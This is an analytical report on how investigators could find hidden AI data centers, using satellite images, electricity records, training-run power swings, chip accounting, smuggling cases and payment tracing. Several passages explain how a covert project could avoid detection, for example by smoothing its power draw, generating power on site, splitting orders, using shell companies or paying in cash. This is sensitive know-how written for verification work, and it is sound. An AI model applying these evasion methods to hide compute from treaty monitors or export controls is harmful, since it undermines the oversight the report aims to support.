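### How much has Epoch AI found?

When Epoch AI opened its database to the public in November 2025, the data centers in it held an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

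Coverage has since grown, and Epoch AI estimated it at 45% as of 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The interval is wide because both the computing power at the known sites and the worldwide total are estimates. The database now has 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts.

Epoch AI mostly learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then uses satellite images to locate and measure them, so 45% is not the chance that satellites would find a given data center. It gives priority to the largest sites, and says that those below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of the total. Much of the missing 55% is therefore in ordinary data centers that nobody is hiding and that Epoch AI has not yet added. The database has few foreign sites. Globaia's *The Build-out* counted three Chinese sites among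 the 86 in an earlier version, and attributed this to what open sources can verify.

Even a vague tip can help find a data center. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings on it, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Someone searching for a covert project might have neither a tip that narrows the search to one county nor a known site to compare against.

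### Could software find a site without a tip?

The best public evidence comes from a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

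Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from this that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues similarly judge that 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find. But the evidence is thin, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range. The classifier missed all four small sites, but with so few sites, its true detection rate for small sites could still be as high as 53% (at 95% confidence).

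Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites the classifier's perfect score above 10 megawatts covers. If there were ten, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%. They also do not report how many buildings the classifier wrongly flagged, so it is unclear whether searching a whole country would produce a hundred false alarms or a hundred thousand.

The federation's analyst, a trained interpreter of satellite images, is much less optimistic. The analyst's report covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and warns that finding even these "from scratch" may not be feasible because the buildings can be too generic. It describes automated detection as mainly conceptual for now, partly because it would need many training images. Clymer's result is a reason to think the report is too pessimistic about recognizing a data center once the software has a good image of it, but the analyst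 may still be right about searching millions of buildings.

A more capable AI analyst could help with both problems. It could compare a hall with designs from several countries, trace the site's history in old images, and rule out a candidate site if the trucks at its doors belong to a supermarket chain. Nobody has published a test of this on data centers whose locations the system did not already have.

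### Why small sites blend in

The cooling equipment changes with size. Koopmanschap and Barten trace this through manufacturers' designs and a US government survey of commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Heat | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, and 3% of smaller ones |
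| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, no towers | 3% of buildings have central chillers (19% of floor space) |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Outdoor condensers like those of ordinary air conditioning | 43% of buildings have packaged air conditioning (58% of floor space) |

Ten thousand chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. Operators don't normally choose them below 5 to 10 megawatts because they aren't economic. An office needs very roughly 100 watts of cooling per square meter, or 0.2 megawatts for 2,000 square meters. A hall of that size with 10 megawatts of cooling has about 50 times what an office would need, and an analyst can see the excess.

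The owner of 1,000 chips can cool them with the same type of chiller that a hospital, hotel or supermarket uses. Koopmanschap and Barten call a chiller plant on a small or mid-size building "unremarkable". Their own statistics don't quite support that, since only 3% of buildings have central chillers, the same as the share of smaller buildings with cooling towers. Seeing either one would multiply the odds that a building is an AI data center by about 33 at most. But a chiller is easier to make look ordinary than a cooling tower, because 1 megawatt of cooling is normal for a 10,000-square-meter office and the owner need only put the chips in a larger building. The United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, and if 3% of them had central chillers, that would be almost 180,000 buildings.

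An installation of only 100 chips has no distinctive signature in satellite images. It fits in a 12-meter container and uses the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of buildings, so seeing that equipment raises the odds that a site is an AI data center by a factor of at most 2.3. Sharper images would not increase this likelihood ratio. Drones and aircraft have the same limit, and a state can close its airspace to them.

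A large AI data center can also be hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly. Large water-cooled chillers also often stand indoors, although the towers that release their heat are outdoors. All these estimates are for sites whose owners make no effort to hide them. A disguised, underground or underwater site would be harder to find.

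### Who uses the chips, and for what?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to tell from satellite images how many chips a data center has, what type they are, and how much power they use. The federation agrees that images cannot show the chips, but thinks an analyst can still use them to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. Epoch AI's results support the federation's view on capacity, at least for large sites with known owners.

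Satellites reveal much less about who uses a data center than about its size and construction. In its entry for *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, Epoch AI lists 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It names Google as the owner without qualification, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". AI companies often rent computing power from other firms under private contracts, so Epoch AI may know a building's owner, size and construction history without knowing whose models run there.

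A data center's purpose is even harder to determine from satellite images. Scher and Thiergart think analysts are unlikely to be able to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers this way, and may struggle to distinguish them from other industrial buildings except by their cooling. A model developer could stop a forbidden training run and start serving customers from the same chips that afternoon, and the site would look the same in an image taken the next day.

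Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), therefore expect satellite and aerial images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses satellite images to test what governments have told it and to plan inspections. Its inspectors have a legal right to visit many sites. An intelligence agency would have no such right at a suspected AI data center abroad, so it would have to look for other evidence from outside, and the electricity supply is an obvious place to start.

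## Can electricity use give a hidden data center away?

An electricity company's records would show a large hidden data center as a customer that uses a lot of power at almost the same rate day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, but a training run keeps its chips busy around the clock because idle chips are expensive.

The records would also show how much energy the site has used over time, which photographs cannot show. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests converting such totals into an estimate of computing. If each H100 uses 1.2 kilowatts and performs 10^15 useful operations per second, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 330 megawatt-hours, whether the owner uses 100 chips or 10,000. At full power, the windowless hall with the 12-megawatt connection would use about 105,000 megawatt-hours a year, enough for roughly 3×10^26 FLOP, or 300 times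 the limit in the MIRI treaty draft. The estimate's accuracy depends on the analyst's guess about the hardware, and the method may only reveal large violations.

### Who else uses power around the clock?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare hidden data centers of three sizes with innocent customers with similar loads. The worldwide counts come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim.

| H100-equivalents | Steady load | Data centers worldwide with at least that load | Other customers with a similar load |
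|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip plants, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere between the other two rows | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, large supermarkets, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or night work |

The top range is a 70% confidence interval and probably too low, because the estimate misses some Chinese sites and some sites that companies run for their own use. Cryptocurrency mines add many more. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts, and the largest use up to 500 megawatts.

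An agency could check every steady load above 10 megawatts, since a large country has perhaps a few thousand such loads. Most would be easy to explain, such as smelters, which take in ore and ship out metal. The most suspicious would be customers whose power use does not fit their stated business, such as a furniture warehouse that draws 12 megawatts all night. An AI analyst could compare power use with stated business for every customer if it had the records.

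Koopmanschap and Barten describe power records and satellite images as independent sources of evidence that narrow the search more together than either does alone. Combining them doesn't help rule out cryptocurrency mines or ordinary cloud providers, which also have heavy cooling and heavy electrical loads. But power records add a lot if the owner has disguised the building, because a false roof doesn't change how much electricity the building uses.

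### How training makes power use swing

Training leaves a more specific trace than a steady load. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes this trace using data from real training runs. The researchers, from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, wanted to protect power grids rather than find hidden sites.

In each step of a training run, every chip first works on its own share of the data and draws close to its maximum power. Then all the chips exchange results while most of their circuits are inactive, so power falls close to the idle level. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together. The cycle can repeat several times a second or take tens of seconds, depending on the job. In the run that Choukse and colleagues analyzed, most of the variation in power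 was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. At the largest sites, total power can swing by tens of megawatts.

An hourly average would hide these swings, so a site's load can appear flat in billing records but vary sharply on a fast meter. The swings could help distinguish training from other uses of a data center, because cryptocurrency machines work independently of one another and chips that answer customers' requests do not all pause at once. Some industrial equipment, such as electric arc furnaces, also has an uneven load, but without the regular pattern of a training run.

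### Could anyone measure the swings from a distance?

Part of the disturbance spreads through the grid. NVIDIA says that sudden load changes can cause spikes or sags in voltage for other customers. Slow oscillations can also make long transmission lines resonate. Choukse and colleagues cite a faulty power plant unit in Florida that drove an oscillation in January 2019 until the operator took the unit out of service. Its output swung by about 200 megawatts. The chips in a 10,000-chip hall draw 7 megawatts at most, so their swing would be about 30 times smaller and hard to detect from far away on a large national grid.

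A sensor also needs to take more than six readings a second to follow a power swing that repeats three times a second. Ordinary billing meters record every 15 minutes or every hour. Grid control rooms typically get a reading from each substation every second or every few seconds, which would catch only the slower swings.

*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari et al., 2026) tests a method for detecting synchronized training from one-second substation readings. (SCADA is the system operators use to monitor and control a grid.) The method looks for substations whose loads move together, as they would if a single training job were spread over several sites. In a simulated grid with three data centers, it flagged 52% of the time windows that contained synchronized activity and wrongly flagged 20.8% of those that did not. It detected five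 of the 13 episodes.

These results are poor for a search, even though the test was easy in some ways. The data centers drew 200 to 250 megawatts each, about 20 times as much as a 10,000-chip hall, and the method started from the substations that served them. Chaudhary and colleagues also used correlations in the same data to decide which windows counted as synchronized, so the score partly measures how well the method agrees with a similar one. The method could still help an agency that already suspects one site, because if that site's load moved in step with another's, the two might be training one model together.

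The best-known sensor study measured distortion in household power, not electricity use. Whisker Labs, which monitors power quality in American homes, and Bloomberg analyzed readings from about 770,000 of the company's home sensors from February to October 2024. According to heise online's *AI energy hunger*, more than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of a large data center. Data Center Dynamics' *AI data centers causing distortions in US power grid* reports that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings were within 50 miles of one.

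The distortion consists of harmonics, which are ripples much faster than the grid's normal 60 cycles a second. Many kinds of power electronics cause them, so they are not specific to training. Data centers also tend to be near cities, where most homes are, which means many homes without distortion will be close to one too. Nor does distortion closely follow the number of data centers. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has an enormous concentration of them, 6% of sensors exceeded the industry limit, while more than a third in Chicago recorded high distortion, according to *AI's energy hunger is straining America's power grids and your home appliances*. Even if distortion always meant a data center was nearby, it would locate the site only to within 20 miles, an area of some 3,300 square kilometers, and a foreign agency is unlikely to have hundreds of thousands of sensors in the homes of the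 state it is watching.

### Smoothing the swings

Data center owners already have reasons to remove the swings, because utilities limit how fast a customer's load may change and the swings can damage equipment. They can do it in three ways:

- **Extra work for the chips.** Software runs pointless calculations whenever the real ones pause. Choukse and colleagues got the slowdown of the main job below 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 3% on a very large cluster, where the software removed the training pulses completely. Users switch it on with a single setting.
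- **A minimum power level in the chip.** Nvidia's GB200 can hold its power at up to 90% of its rated maximum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, this added 10.5% to the energy used. Brief peaks can still reach 110%, so a swing of about a fifth of the chip's rated power can remain.
- **Energy storage in the racks.** Batteries or capacitors charge when the chips pause and discharge when they work, which wastes little energy. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, kept swings within grid limits without any change to the training software. They tested this on a 10-kilowatt prototype, about a thousandth of the size of the hall.

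A covert project could use any of these methods, and a few percent of extra computing time is a minor drawback if it helps keep the project secret. The absence of swings would therefore be almost no evidence about whether a site trains models. As ordinary companies adopt smoothing for their own reasons, it will not look suspicious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it would likely be difficult to classify what chips are doing from their power use when a state is trying to mislead inspectors, even though it assumes the inspectors have some access. Smoothing does not reduce the average load, however, so the meter would still show the 12 megawatts.

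### Getting the data without permission

Utilities and grid operators have records of their customers' electricity use. In a cooperating country, a monitoring body could ask them for a list of every customer above a certain load. Koopmanschap and Barten list this cooperation as a requirement of power monitoring. The need for cooperation is the method's main weakness, because a state that hides a data center can order its utility to falsify its records or bill the power to a nearby steelworks.

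Official electricity statistics are easier to get than a utility's own records, but they usually cover whole regions or industries, which is too coarse to show one customer. Hacking into the utility's computers could provide much better data. But unlike taking a satellite photograph, it may look to the grid's defenders like preparation for shutting the grid down.

An outsider can also estimate the power a line carries by placing a device nearby to measure its magnetic field, which varies with the current. Two energy traders founded the American company Genscape in 1999 to do this near power stations and sell the readings to other traders, according to Energy Risk's *Pioneers power*. Wood Mackenzie's *Japan Power Solutions* advertises 327 monitors that watch 240 generating units in Japan, including 71 missing from HJKS, a public disclosure system for Japanese power plants. Yes Energy's *60-Second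 Power Grid Monitoring Technology for Better Decisions* says its American service covers single sites, including data centers, at intervals as short as a minute. These are vendors' claims, but traders pay for the data. In a hostile country, an agency would have to send someone to plant a device beside the right line, so the method suits confirming a suspicion about a particular site.

Analysts can estimate a hidden site's electricity use from pictures and scraps of published information. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) recounts how the CIA estimated the power supply of secret Soviet atomic plants in the Urals. The power supply mattered because a plant's output of bomb material was proportional to it. The Soviet Union treated the region's electricity system as secret and censored what it published about it.

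In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's power supply, found a magazine photograph of the control room for the regional power network in Sverdlovsk. A wall display in the room showed the whole network, with the names and meters taped over. Reeves recognized one hydroelectric station from the pattern of its connections, which a Soviet trade journal had printed, and used it as a starting point to identify the others. He drew on about 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons that showed where power lines cut through forests.

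By April 1959 Reeves had estimated the power supply to a uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the pictures showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high. The estimate was impressive, but the CIA already knew about the plant, which used a hundred times as much power as a 10,000-chip hall. An AI analyst could probably have found and cross-checked the published items much faster, but it could not have supplied the balloon photographs, one set of which came from a balloon recovered from the water in Iceland.

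### Looking for missing electricity

The CIA's economists meanwhile tried to work out the same plants' consumption by subtraction:

hidden use = generation + imports − exports − losses − known use.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites a similar check by economists, who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. An analyst searching for a hidden data center would instead look for more electricity use than the known economy can explain. The state may falsify its generation figures, but an outsider can check them against coal deliveries, gas flows and power station activity.

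Subtraction works badly for small sites because every error in the large numbers ends up in the small one. Suppose a region generates 4,000 megawatts on average, known to within 2%. It loses 240 megawatts in transmission, give or take 40, and its known customers use about 3,700, give or take 3%. If these errors are independent, the uncertainty in the result is

√(80² + 40² + 111²) ≈ 143 megawatts.

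A hall with 10,000 chips would use too little electricity to stand out from the margin of error, and one with 100,000 chips would use about as much as the margin. Tracking changes from month to month would help, because a constant error cancels out, but new factories also change electricity use.

A surplus also would not show where the power goes. A declassified CIA report from the satellite era estimated that the Urals had 6,500 megawatts of capacity available. The search for new industries that could account for the large amount of power "proved fruitless" in cloud-free areas.

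### Power that never reaches the grid

The owner of a covert project can avoid the utility by generating power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively straightforward at any scale, and they note that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own electricity could make on-site generation look normal. An owner might also put the chips inside a power plant's grounds, where their electricity would never pass through a customer's meter.

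On-site generators need fuel, which also leaves traces. At 40% efficiency, a 12-megawatt diesel plant burns about 72,000 liters a day, enough to fill two large tanker trucks. A gas plant with the same output burns about 72,000 cubic meters a day, roughly as much as 15,000 American homes. Gas arrives by pipe, so there are no trucks to count, but the gas company has a record of the customer. Solar panels would need more than a square kilometer of land, plus batteries for the night, and would be obvious from above.

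Fuel deliveries are most likely to reveal a project that runs for months. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips would need more than 8 million liters of diesel over about four months. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, would take just over a day and need about 83,000 liters. The owner could store that much in a few tanks before starting, and data centers with backup generators already have a reason to keep diesel on site.

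## Can chips and money be traced to a hidden data center?

A covert project can disguise its building and generate its own electricity, but it still has to obtain chips. A handful of companies make nearly all of the world's AI chips, and 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million. An investigator could therefore trace either the chips or the payments. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, partly because a project can distribute training across several small sites.

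### Counting the world's chips

Chip accounting sets an upper limit on hidden computing power by subtraction:

hidden chips ≤ chips produced − chips traced to known owners − chips worn out.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many chips investigators could not trace. Manufacturers had produced about 20.2 million chips, and Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

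These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Recent chips are much faster than the H100, so anyone searching for a million H100-equivalents could be looking for fewer than half a million physical chips.

The remainder is also uncertain. Epoch AI infers the number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue and prices, because Nvidia doesn't publish a count. The ownership figures leave out unsold stock, and Nvidia's inventory alone was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated the unlisted category by about 1 million H100-equivalents because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips. That error was about as large as the quantity Koopmanschap and Barten treat as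 unaccounted for. A project with 10,000 chips would have one two-thousandth of the world total, far too few for this kind of subtraction to reveal.

Worn-out chips hardly affect the estimate of the total stock yet, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments would make up most of it even if no chip ever failed. Scrapping could matter later, because an owner might report working chips as scrapped, and an inspector would have to see them destroyed to be sure.

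These figures are already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google, equal to a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the share of chips unaccounted for stays the same, their number grows as fast as the total.

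A more basic weakness is that Epoch AI traces chips to owners, not to users or buildings. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. A government could order a cloud company to hand over 10,000 chips it already owns, and there would be no purchase, shipment or payment to notice. A state's covert project could therefore use any chip the state can commandeer, which in China's case includes all 1.12 million.

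### A few factories make almost everything

The balance would be much tighter if someone counted chips as they left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a supply chain concentrated in few enough companies to make this feasible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

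Records from each point in the chip supply chain can be used to check the others. The think tank IFP estimates that making 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could delay about 75,000 of its newer B200s, because both use the same memory stacks. Someone who knew how many stacks a chip designer had bought could estimate how many chips it could build and compare that with the number it reported.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret factory could not make leading AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. If a treaty body tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared data center, it would need to search only for chips made before the treaty. World computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, a hidden million H100-equivalents would fall from 5% of the world total to about 0.6% in two years, although the same chips could train better models each year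 as methods improved. If the treaty stopped chip production, the hidden chips' share of the total would not shrink in this way.

China is building a chip supply chain whose output is harder for outsiders to count. Epoch AI's method relies on sellers that publish revenue, and Huawei publishes much less about its Ascend AI chips than Nvidia does about its own. Epoch AI's median estimate of official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves about 720,000 of the 1.12 million, presumably most of them Huawei's. The Chinese government could also divert chips from the factory before they entered any record.

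Huawei produces much less computing power than Nvidia, but its output could still be large relative to one project's needs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and possibly around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. If Nvidia sold 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4% of that would be 400,000, enough for 40 halls of 10,000. Epoch AI also estimates that a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. That is still several times the capacity of a hall with 10,000 H100s.

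Tracking finished chips can also miss diverted parts. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a page from a company that sells corporate data, relays the research firm SemiAnalysis's account of how banned Samsung memory reached China. Intermediaries used weak solder to attach the memory to a cheap processor, and the buyer then removed the memory for reuse. If that is right, neither a count of finished chips nor a count of memory stacks would have revealed the diversion, because the chips were worthless and the memory sale looked legitimate.

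### What smuggling cases show

The closest thing to a real test of chip tracing is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The United States restricted their export in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have since gotten large numbers of chips past these controls, and nobody knows exactly how many.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents across 2024 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

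Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. One scales up the known cases of chips leaving legal channels to account for undetected ones, which gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because some cases count toward both.

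The first route also depends on a guess about how much smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI assumed, based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, that they had noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips. The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Taken at face value, they would imply a total of 350,000 if investigators notice 80% of smuggling, and 2.8 million if they notice 10%. Because Epoch AI's estimate assumes a detection rate, it is not evidence of how good detection is.

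The individual cases are more informative. The table combines Epoch AI's list with findings from C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, and from a Financial Times investigation summarized in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

| Case | Alleged size | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker (US indictment, 2026) | $2.5 billion of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents | The buyer could not store or use so many servers |
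| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (press investigation) | 50,000 chips, about 111,000 H100-equivalents | It imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at its sites |
| Servers shipped from Malaysia to China, 2024–25 | About $3.2 billion | China recorded $3.8 billion of imports and Malaysia only $0.6 billion of exports |
| Gray-market sales in China, April to July 2025 | More than $1 billion | Journalists found sellers and sales contracts |
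| Chinese universities and institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips, worth $1.7 million | The buyers' own procurement records |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases, and the allegations in both are unproven. The Supermicro indictment explicitly claims that only $510 million worth of the servers reached China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. American prosecutors have also brought smaller cases. One, involving a company called Hao Global, led to a plea deal, and 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. Another, against ALX Solutions, involved about 1,600 chips, and a third, against people linked to the firm Janford Realtor, involved about 400.

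Most of the evidence comes from comparing two records that should agree, such as chip imports and the chips on site, or one country's exports and another's imports. An AI analyst could run these comparisons every month for every importer and every pair of countries. Some results would be ambiguous. For example, Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, 366% more than a year before. Smuggling could explain the jump, and the United States had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). But Malaysia's data center boom could also explain it.

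Smugglers can get past a single inspection more easily than a running count of their chips. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI lists those chips as diverted by smugglers. In Megaspeed's case, the count was revealing because someone could compare it with years of import records.

Smuggling cases may make tracing look easier than it would be against a covert project, because the Chinese side had little reason to hide. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China. Sellers advertised online, universities published their purchases and Chinese customs officers recorded the servers. A state with a secret data center could keep its purchases out of all these records. On the other hand, journalists and nonprofits produced much of the public evidence without access to bank records or classified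 intelligence. American export officials had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the suspect buyer long before the case became public, so agencies probably know of more cases than they have disclosed.

Tracing also tends to stop at the border. Epoch AI estimates how many chips reached China but doesn't identify the buildings they are in. The most specific public report on locations is from Quartz, which describes plans by Chinese firms to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts, though plans don't show that the chips arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track, but a senior Commerce Department official contradicted him.

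Developers can sometimes train models on chips abroad without moving the chips. According to Fortune (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. In such a case, every chip could be where its owner said it was. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so this may not be a violation. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that includes such access to Western cloud services and puts China's computing power at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, well above what chip shipments alone suggest.

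### Could chips report where they are?

Servers in known places could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to their messages. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Several servers can narrow the position to a country or region, though not to a building.

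Each chip signs its replies with a secret key stored in its hardware to prove that the right chip is answering. Scher and Thiergart consider this key the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could use a small computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in another country. They expect that chips will need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on the method.

A covert project could also disconnect its chips. If every owner had to keep chips responding, an unresponsive chip would be a weak clue. If 1% of 10 million chips were unresponsive at any moment because of breakdowns, repairs or network faults, an agency would have 100,000 to explain, and a project with 10,000 more would increase that number by a tenth. An AI analyst could look for clusters of unresponsive chips from the same shipment or reseller, which ordinary breakdowns would not produce.

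None of this is routine yet. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on export-controlled chips, and members of Congress were still urging its passage in 2026. In late 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that could help customers track their chips, but installation is optional, and the owner of a hidden data center would not install it.

Export policy has meanwhile moved toward more legal sales. A January 2026 US rule allows exports of the H200 to China case by case, and IFP reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than 2 million of the chips by that month. Shipments had not yet begun. Buyers who can get chips legally don't need smugglers, and without location checks, the seller may know which company received the chips but not where they went next.

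### Following the money

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and only two include financial intelligence. Payments are still worth tracing, because besides chips, a covert project has to pay for chillers, transformers, backup generators, network switches and a building, and several of these come from specialized suppliers.

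The buyer can hide behind shell companies, which exist on paper to hold money or sign contracts for someone else. Suppose a property firm leases the windowless hall with the 12-megawatt connection, a trading company buys the chillers, an engineering firm pays for the transformers, and a company in Singapore orders the servers. Each payment would look ordinary to the bank that handles it.

An AI analyst with access to company registers, customs data and bank records could look for links between the four firms. The trading company and the engineering firm might share a director whose name appears in Chinese characters in one register and in two different spellings elsewhere. The rent and the deposit for the servers might come from the same account. Language models are well suited to matching names across languages and millions of records, which is slow work for people.

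An investigation could start with suspicious-transaction reports. Many countries require banks to tell a government office about payments they suspect are connected with crime. A bank doesn't need proof to file a report, and might do so because a firm with no employees received $20 million and sent it abroad the next day. Authorities in the United States alone receive millions of these reports a year, so most get little attention. An AI analyst could check each one against purchases of data center equipment.

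Finding the four firms' common owner would still not show that the project was covert, because honest developers also put the land, the building and the equipment into separate companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some xAI sites, and that Meta's Hyperion will have a similar structure. If 90% of covert projects and 30% of ordinary data centers used linked companies, the likelihood ratio would be only 3. A purchase that doesn't fit the buyer's business would be stronger evidence. For example, Janford Realtor's name suggests that it sells houses, a business that wouldn't need 400 AI chips.

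Ownership records can also be inconclusive. C4ADS traced the owners of Megaspeed, which had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and concluded that they "may have ties" to China. Bloomberg had compared the company's imports with the chips on site and found 50,000 missing. When both kinds of evidence are available, counting hardware seems to give a more definite answer than tracing owners.

### Copying the rules against money laundering

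Some people would like to extend banks' duties to companies that supply AI infrastructure. Chip distributors, server makers, cloud companies and suppliers of large cooling and power equipment would have to find out who their customers really are, keep records and report suspicious orders to a central office. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require at least cloud companies to identify their customers.

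The main advantage is that the central office could see a whole project, while each supplier sees only a part. A chiller maker has no reason to worry about an order for eight warehouse chillers, but an office that also knew about the transformers and network switches could recognize a data center and check whether anyone had declared it. This might work well against a company hiding a project from its own government.

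Reporting would work less well when the people who have to report are involved. The defendants in the Supermicro case worked for the seller and allegedly directed the orders. Buyers could also split their orders to stay below a reporting limit, as money launderers do with deposits. Epoch AI cites a Chinese vendor whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 200 per order, a project could collect 10,000 chips in 50 orders through different firms. A lower limit would catch more of these orders but would also bring in reports about universities, hospitals and small companies.

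Cash leaves no bank record, but it is only practical for small purchases. A $100 bill weighs one gram, so $3 million in cash, enough for 100 chips, weighs 30 kilograms and fits into a couple of suitcases. The $300 million needed for 10,000 chips weighs three tonnes, and few large suppliers would accept that much cash. Cash could therefore help hide the small sites that satellites and power records already miss.

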